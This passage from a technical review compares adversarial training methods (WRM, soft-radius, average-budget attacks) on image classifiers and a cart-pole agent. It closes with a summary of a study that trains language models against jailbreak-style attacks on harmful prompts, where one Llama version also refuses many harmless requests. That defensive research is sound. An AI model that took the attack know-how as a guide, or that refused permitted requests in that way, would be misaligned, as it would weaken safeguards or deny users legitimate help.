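In the main experiments, the first step lasted one epoch and τ was (t − 1)/t in round t, so u was the average of w's values at the end of each epoch. The method takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training.

Its stability comes from separating the kinks from the slow updates to u. Replacing one training example moves the exact solution of the first step by at most 2G/(n(μ − l)), even if the loss has kinks. The second step amounts to gradient descent on the smooth function M. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap is of order

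G²T^q/(n · min(l, μ − l))

where T now counts rounds. This has no separate term in ε, but it assumes that the first step ends within order 1/((μ − l)n) of its exact solution. By Xiao and colleagues' own estimate, reaching such accuracy takes about n² steps, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples. One epoch with batches of 128 has 391 steps, so the guarantee does not cover the networks they trained.

They first tested the method on a problem that matches the theory, by estimating the centre of a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution using a loss with kinks. As the sample grew from 10 to 100,000 points, the generalisation gap approached zero with the new method but not with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In adversarial training on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy no longer declined in the later epochs when the new method was used. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack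 for a large network, with and without extra images labelled by another model.

| Training loss | Ordinary descent | Moreau envelope method |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% |
| Pointwise, extra data | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES, extra data | 59.45% | 62.76% |

The improvement was about 3 points with TRADES and 1 point or less with the pointwise loss. Extra data added 7 to 8 points in every case. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that robust overfitting and a shortage of data are separate problems whose harmful effects add up.

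Their other tests suggest that nearly all of the benefit comes from averaging the parameters over training rather than from smoothing. They varied μ from 0.00001 to 100,000 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, and accuracy under attack stayed between 62.4% and 63.9% with no clear trend. At μ = 0, where the method reduces to plain averaging, accuracy was 63.2%. The averaging rate τ mattered much more, as accuracy fell from 63.2% at τ = 0.995 to 56.9% at τ = 0, where there is no averaging. The stability theorem does not cover plain averaging.

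## Measured robustness: penalised, distributional and pointwise training compared

The available bounds are far too loose to predict how accurate a large network will be under attack, so training methods have to be compared by experiment. WRM did well in the first experiments, which used small problems and weak attacks. On larger image networks, WRM with a fixed γ has mostly done worse than pointwise training. The distributional methods that beat pointwise training either adjusted the penalty during training or used a stronger search for the worst perturbation.

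### Handwritten digits in 2018

Sinha and colleagues compared WRM on MNIST with ordinary training and three pointwise methods: the fast gradient method, an iterated version of it, and PGD. The pointwise methods trained against Euclidean perturbations with a radius equal to the root mean square distance that WRM's adversary moved the training images. Under PGD attacks, all the adversarially trained models made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and WRM made the fewest. WRM also did best when the attack limited the change to each pixel, and when simpler gradient attacks replaced PGD.

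This set-up favoured WRM because, as explained earlier, the conversion gives the pointwise methods an adversary no stronger than WRM's, and none of them had trained against a pixel limit. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which the pointwise methods did train against a pixel limit. To set it, they took the largest pixel change that WRM's adversary made to each training image and averaged these values over the training set. This limit was fairly large because a Euclidean adversary concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels.

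With a weak training adversary, WRM matched the other methods. With a stronger one, it did better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially those that limit the change to each pixel. This is consistent with the theory of Sinha and colleagues, who claimed guarantees only for small to moderate perturbations.

Sinha and colleagues also lowered the attacker's penalty until each model misclassified a particular image of an 8. The WRM model classified its altered image as a 3. They judged that WRM's mistakes on this and other digits consistently looked reasonable to the human eye, and that the other models' mistakes did so less often.

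### Balancing a pole

The same paper tested the penalty on a control task, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. After every simulated step, the adversary replaced the next state ŝ with the state s that minimised

reward(s) + γ c(s, ŝ)

The reward was highest when the pole was vertical, so the adversary tilted the pole further and incurred a penalty for the change. An episode ended when the pole fell too far, the cart strayed too far or 400 steps had passed. The table gives the mean number of steps over 1,000 trials.

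| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents reached 400 steps with a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity. The robust agent's gains in the harder environments are large, with standard errors below five steps. It also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the perturbations made it explore more. There was no pointwise agent to compare with, because the amount of perturbation the penalised adversary uses changes with the agent's behaviour, and Sinha and colleagues saw no well-defined radius to set for a pointwise adversary. The experiment therefore shows that training with a penalised adversary is much better than training without an adversary.

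### A penalty weight that changes during training

Bui and colleagues applied their soft-radius method, which adjusts the penalty weight after each batch, to PGD training, TRADES and MART. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 per pixel, then attacked all 10,000 test images with 200 steps of PGD and 1,000 of them with AutoAttack. Each cell gives accuracy with the usual hard radius, then with the soft one.

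| Base method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4% → 86.4% | 46.0% → 48.9% | 42.5% → 44.8% |
| TRADES | 80.8% → 84.4% | 51.9% → 53.6% | 49.1% → 49.9% |
| MART | 81.9% → 80.1% | 53.3% → 54.1% | 48.2% → 49.1% |

With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than that, but the AutoAttack gains for TRADES and MART could still be due to chance.

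The results for a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, are better evidence because Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the whole test set. Accuracy rose slightly for all three methods: from 52.12% to 52.98% for PGD training, from 53.82% to 54.45% for TRADES, and from 53.91% to 54.40% for a method that also perturbs the network's weights. PGD training gained much more, from 40.85% to 47.31%, under a Euclidean attack by Carlini and Wagner that none of the models had trained against.

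The soft radius seemed to help most when the attack exceeded the training radius. On MNIST, with training at 0.3 per pixel and a PGD attack at 0.4, TRADES scored 0.6% with a hard radius and 94.5% with a soft one. I would not rely on the 94.5% without testing a stronger attack, because PGD missed some errors even at 0.3, where the soft-radius model scored 96.9% under PGD but 92.2% under AutoAttack. An attack at 0.4 is also close to the 0.5 radius at which an attacker could turn every image the same grey.

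A small artificial example from Bui and colleagues suggests why a softer limit might help. One class forms a single cluster with 10% of the points, and the other forms two clusters with 50% and 40%. Under a strong attack, the best boundary lies close to the small cluster, misclassifying some of that cluster's points to protect the rest. With a training radius of 1 and a test radius of 2, soft-radius training reached 82.6% accuracy and PGD training 74.5%. The soft adversary could move points near the boundary further than the radius, which shifted the boundary towards the small cluster. A pointwise adversary with a larger radius might have done the same.

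### WRM on larger networks

Bui and colleagues also trained WRM itself on CIFAR-10 at six penalty weights. The table shows their results under the same pixel-limited attacks as before, with their values of γ converted to the half-squared cost.

| γ | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 33.9% | 32.6% |
| 1 | 83.7% | 40.9% | 39.8% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 45.4% | 43.6% |
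| 0.2 | 71.6% | 47.5% | 45.2% |
| 0.1 | 65.0% | 46.6% | 43.4% |

The main comparison uses γ = 1, where WRM is less accurate than PGD training on clean images and under both attacks. But at γ = 0.2, WRM beats PGD training under both attacks, though its clean accuracy is almost 15 points lower. TRADES is still clearly better, with higher accuracy under attack than any of the WRM models and a clean accuracy of 80.8%.

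Lowering the penalty γ below 0.2 no longer improves robustness. The inner search may be failing, as the theory predicts it can, or the perturbations may have become too strong for the network to learn from. These results don't directly test the theory of WRM, because a standard ResNet-18 contains ReLUs, so no γ makes its penalised loss concave. The Euclidean penalty is also a poor match for the pixel-limited attack.

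The results on MNIST were much worse. WRM scored 91.8% on clean images, 27.1% under PGD and 4.5% under AutoAttack, while PGD training scored 99.4%, 94.0% and 88.9%. Yet Bui and colleagues roughly reproduced the 2018 results with the 2018 network, and concluded that WRM works much less well on larger architectures.

The size of the attack probably matters too. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, close to the average image's Euclidean norm of 9.21. Sinha and colleagues had already found WRM weak against large attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

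### Better searches at a fixed penalty

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested a Euclidean penalty more fairly, because their attacks were also Euclidean. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then adversarially for 50 more with each method. The penalised methods all used λ = 30, which is equivalent to γ = 60 under the half-squared cost. Pointwise training used a radius of 0.5, the same as the test attacks. Particle ascent is the search that WRM itself uses. The last column averages over 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity.

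| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | 81.92% |
| Particle ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 79.20% |
| Pointwise | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 79.89% |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 83.23% |
| Input-convex map | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 82.77% |

WRM's search trailed pointwise training by about one percentage point, even when the attack used the same transport cost. Better searches at the same penalty weight outperformed pointwise training. Using a network for the transport map was not enough in itself, since an unconstrained network reached only 44.27% under AutoAttack, compared with 57.71% for an input-convex network of the same depth and width.

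A model can also look robust because its gradients don't lead PGD to strong attacks. AutoAttack includes a random search that uses no gradients, so a big drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is a warning sign. The drop was 0.4 points for the input-convex map and 3.55 for particle ascent.

This experiment's pointwise baseline is weak. In the overfitting experiments described earlier, Rice and colleagues reached 71.6% with pointwise training at almost the same Euclidean radius, 128/255, which is 18 points above the pointwise model here and 13 above the input-convex one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they did not aim to build a state-of-the-art training pipeline. Their ranking may hold for short adversarial training after a clean start, but nobody has shown that the input-convex map improves on a well-trained pointwise model.

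One argument for distributional training is that it resists natural changes in the data, but the results were mixed. On two newly collected test sets for the CIFAR-10 classes, the input-convex model scored 82.56% and 80.12%, and the pointwise model scored 80.28% and 76.81%. Ordinary training beat both, with 87.12% and 83.14%. It was also best on the mildest corruptions, but on the most severe ones it scored 68.41%, compared with 74.51% for multi-start particle ascent.

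### Control with an adversary over physics

The same paper tested the cart and pole again, but the adversary changed the pole's mass and length instead of the next state, the agent learned with a standard policy-gradient method, and episodes could last 1,000 steps. The step counts are therefore not comparable with those from 2018. The table shows the mean over 1,000 test runs at λ = 1.

| Environment | Ordinary | Particle ascent | Pointwise | Multi-start | Input-convex |
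|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 186 | 342 | 345 | 570 | 829 |
| Heavy pole | 179 | 279 | 286 | 426 | 725 |
| Short pole | 156 | 236 | 240 | 342 | 562 |
| Strong gravity | 158 | 238 | 244 | 340 | 473 |

Particle ascent and pointwise training performed almost equally, while the two improved searches did much better. But the ordinary agent managed only 186 of 1,000 steps in the original environment, where the 2018 ordinary agent almost reached its cap. The gaps must therefore partly reflect how well each agent had learned the basic task after 100 epochs. The published standard errors cover repeated test runs of one trained agent, so they don't measure how much the result would change if training were repeated.

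Training against a stronger adversary did not reliably help. In the original environment, the agent trained with particle ascent lasted 383 steps at λ = 0.1, 255 at λ = 0.5 and 342 at λ = 1. The input-convex agent did best there at λ = 1, the highest penalty tested and so the weakest adversary.

### Fine-tuning against an average budget

All the image tests so far used pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues trained and tested against an attacker who can shift budget between images. They used a hard Wasserstein ball of order 2 with radius δ = 8/255, measuring how far each image moved by its largest pixel change.

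The attack uses the loss described earlier, which is zero for images the model already gets wrong. For a correctly classified image, it is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by the gap between the highest and the third highest, with a minus sign in front. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5. One attack step moves every pixel of an image in the direction that raises this loss, by

(δ/20) · ‖g‖₁/Υ

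Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the image's loss gradient, and Υ is the root mean square of ‖g‖₁ over the data set. After each of the 20 steps, a projection brings the data back inside the ball.

Running this attack on the whole training set at every update would be too slow, so Bai and colleagues gave each batch its own budget, equal to δ times the ratio of the batch's Υ to the overall Υ. If a batch's gradients are 1.5 times as large as usual, the attack may move its images 1.5 times as far. If the model stayed fixed, the squares of these budgets would average δ², so the whole attack would stay within the ball.

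The fine-tuning started from networks that others had already trained for pointwise robustness. It first added a little noise to the weights, or reset the last layer and trained only that, and then trained for up to 20 epochs on a TRADES loss with the new attack. All of it used the original CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the best result for each network, before and after fine-tuning.

| Extra images in the original training | Clean | Pointwise attack | Average-budget attack |
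|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| None (a 2024 network) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| External photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic, 200 epochs | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic, 2,400 epochs | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

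Accuracy under the average-budget attack rose for all five networks. The three previously trained on extra data lost 1.4 to 3.1 points under the pointwise attack, probably because they were now being trained on far fewer images. Every network also lost some clean accuracy.

The effect of retraining depended heavily on the settings. Retraining only the last layer made the TRADES network less robust to both attacks, but it was the best option for the network in the fourth row. Retraining every layer of that network at the higher learning rate cut its pointwise accuracy to 31.1%.

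The pointwise gains for the first two networks need a stronger test, because Bai and colleagues measured them with a 20-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Bui and colleagues report 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same TRADES network, with the same clean accuracy of 84.92%. The 20-step attack therefore overstates that network's robustness by about 4 points, more than the 2.9 points the network gained from fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues also included no control network given the same extra training against a pointwise adversary, so some of the improvement may come from training longer.

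### When a lower worst-case loss means more errors

Nearly all these methods train on cross-entropy or a similar loss, while the tables report accuracy. Le and colleagues proved that these two measures can rank models in opposite orders.

Suppose there are two classes, and no attack within the budget changes either model's predictions. Model A classifies every image correctly but gives the right class a probability of only 51%, so its loss is −log 0.51, or 0.673. Model B gives the right class 49% on 90% of the images, which it therefore gets wrong, and almost 100% on the rest. Its average loss is about 0.9 × 0.713 = 0.642. Model B has the lower worst-case loss, but its robust accuracy is 10%, compared with 100% for model A.

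Loss and accuracy can disagree more when there are more classes. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a probability of only 11%, and so a loss of 2.2, while a wrong prediction can have a loss of 0.71. Le and colleagues proved that for cross-entropy and several other common losses, at any positive budget, a model with no robust errors can have a higher worst-case loss than a model that is wrong almost everywhere. The result holds for Wasserstein distances of every order, so it applies to both pointwise training and training with an average budget.

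They also identified every loss that is free of the problem. Such a loss must take a single value for all correct predictions with a given label, and a fixed amount more for all wrong ones. Without an adversary, the argument is short:

- On a single image, two models that are both right have the same error, so they must have the same loss. The same goes for two models that are both wrong.
- On two images with different labels, a model that misses only the first has the same error as one that misses only the second. The extra loss for a mistake must therefore be the same for every label.

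Gradient descent can't use a loss like this, because the loss jumps at the decision boundary and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Any practical training loss can therefore misrank some pair of models.

The theorem doesn't show how often this disagreement occurs, because it allows arbitrary classifiers, chosen to make it as large as possible. Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that ranked one way by error under their attacks and the other way by cross-entropy, but a search for such pairs can't show how common they are. The disagreement disappears when the worst-case loss is close to zero, because every mistake has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. CIFAR-10 networks are far from that level, since one with 50% accuracy under attack has an average loss of at least 0.35.

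### Stronger average-budget attacks

Because of this mismatch, Le and colleagues attack the error rate directly. For each correctly classified image, they look for the nearest input that the model gets wrong:

1. Pick the few wrong classes with the highest scores.
2. For each one, step in the direction that raises its score relative to the correct class, until the model makes a mistake.
3. Repeatedly halve the last step to find a point just past the boundary.
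4. Keep the closest mistake found for any of these classes.

The attack then uses the budget on the images closest to being misclassified. Suppose five images lie 5, 8, 9, 12 and 20 brightness steps from their nearest mistakes, and the order-2 budget is 8. The squared distances may add up to at most 5 × 8² = 320. The first four images use 25 + 64 + 81 + 144 = 314, so all four fail. The remaining 6 units move 6/400 = 1.5% of the last image's weight. Accuracy drops to 19.7%, compared with 60% under a fixed radius of 8.

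Splitting the last image's weight lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points here and hardly matters on a full test set. Stopping just past the boundary matters much more. When Le and colleagues added the halving step to other attacks, mean accuracy under average budgets fell by 3 to 20 points.

The next table shows results for one ResNet-18 per data set. The radius is 8/255 for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The third and fourth columns compare the attack of Bai and colleagues with the version mentioned earlier that reallocates the budget. The fifth column uses the search described above.

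| Data set | Pointwise, AutoAttack | Average budget, earlier attack | With reallocation | Nearest-mistake search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.54% | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.68% | 14.52% | 8.14% | 4.09% |
| ImageNet | 25.26% | 15.26% | 8.29% | 2.65% |

The CIFAR-10 model loses at least 30 points of accuracy when the attacker can share budget between images, compared with the loss of about 9 points found by the earlier attack. The measured accuracies are still upper limits on the true robust accuracy, since a better search could find misclassified points closer to the original images. Over ten CIFAR-10 models, the new search gave a mean accuracy of 29.5%, compared with 33.6% for the earlier attack with reallocation. For a fixed radius, however, AutoAttack was stronger than the new search on all three models.

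These results cast doubt on the average-budget scores for the fine-tuned networks. The 50.53% for TRADES comes from the kind of attack that overstated accuracy by more than 20 points on the CIFAR-10 model here. Fine-tuning may still have helped, since the scores before and after it come from the same attack. But the network also trained against that attack, and could have become better at resisting it than at resisting average-budget attacks in general.

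### Language models

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) apply distributional training to language models in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, but they measure distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They start from existing methods that perturb the numerical representation of a harmful prompt and train the model to refuse it. They then add a second adversary that gives more weight to the prompts with the highest loss, within a limit on the divergence. On Mistral-7B, adding this step to one such method cut the average success rate of four types of attack from 44.1% to 20.6%, in a test with 40 harmful requests. One version for Llama-3-8B stopped every attack, but its score on harmless requests fell to 65%. The method has no Wasserstein penalty, because the reweighting cannot change the content of a prompt and the perturbations keep the fixed limit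 of the original method.
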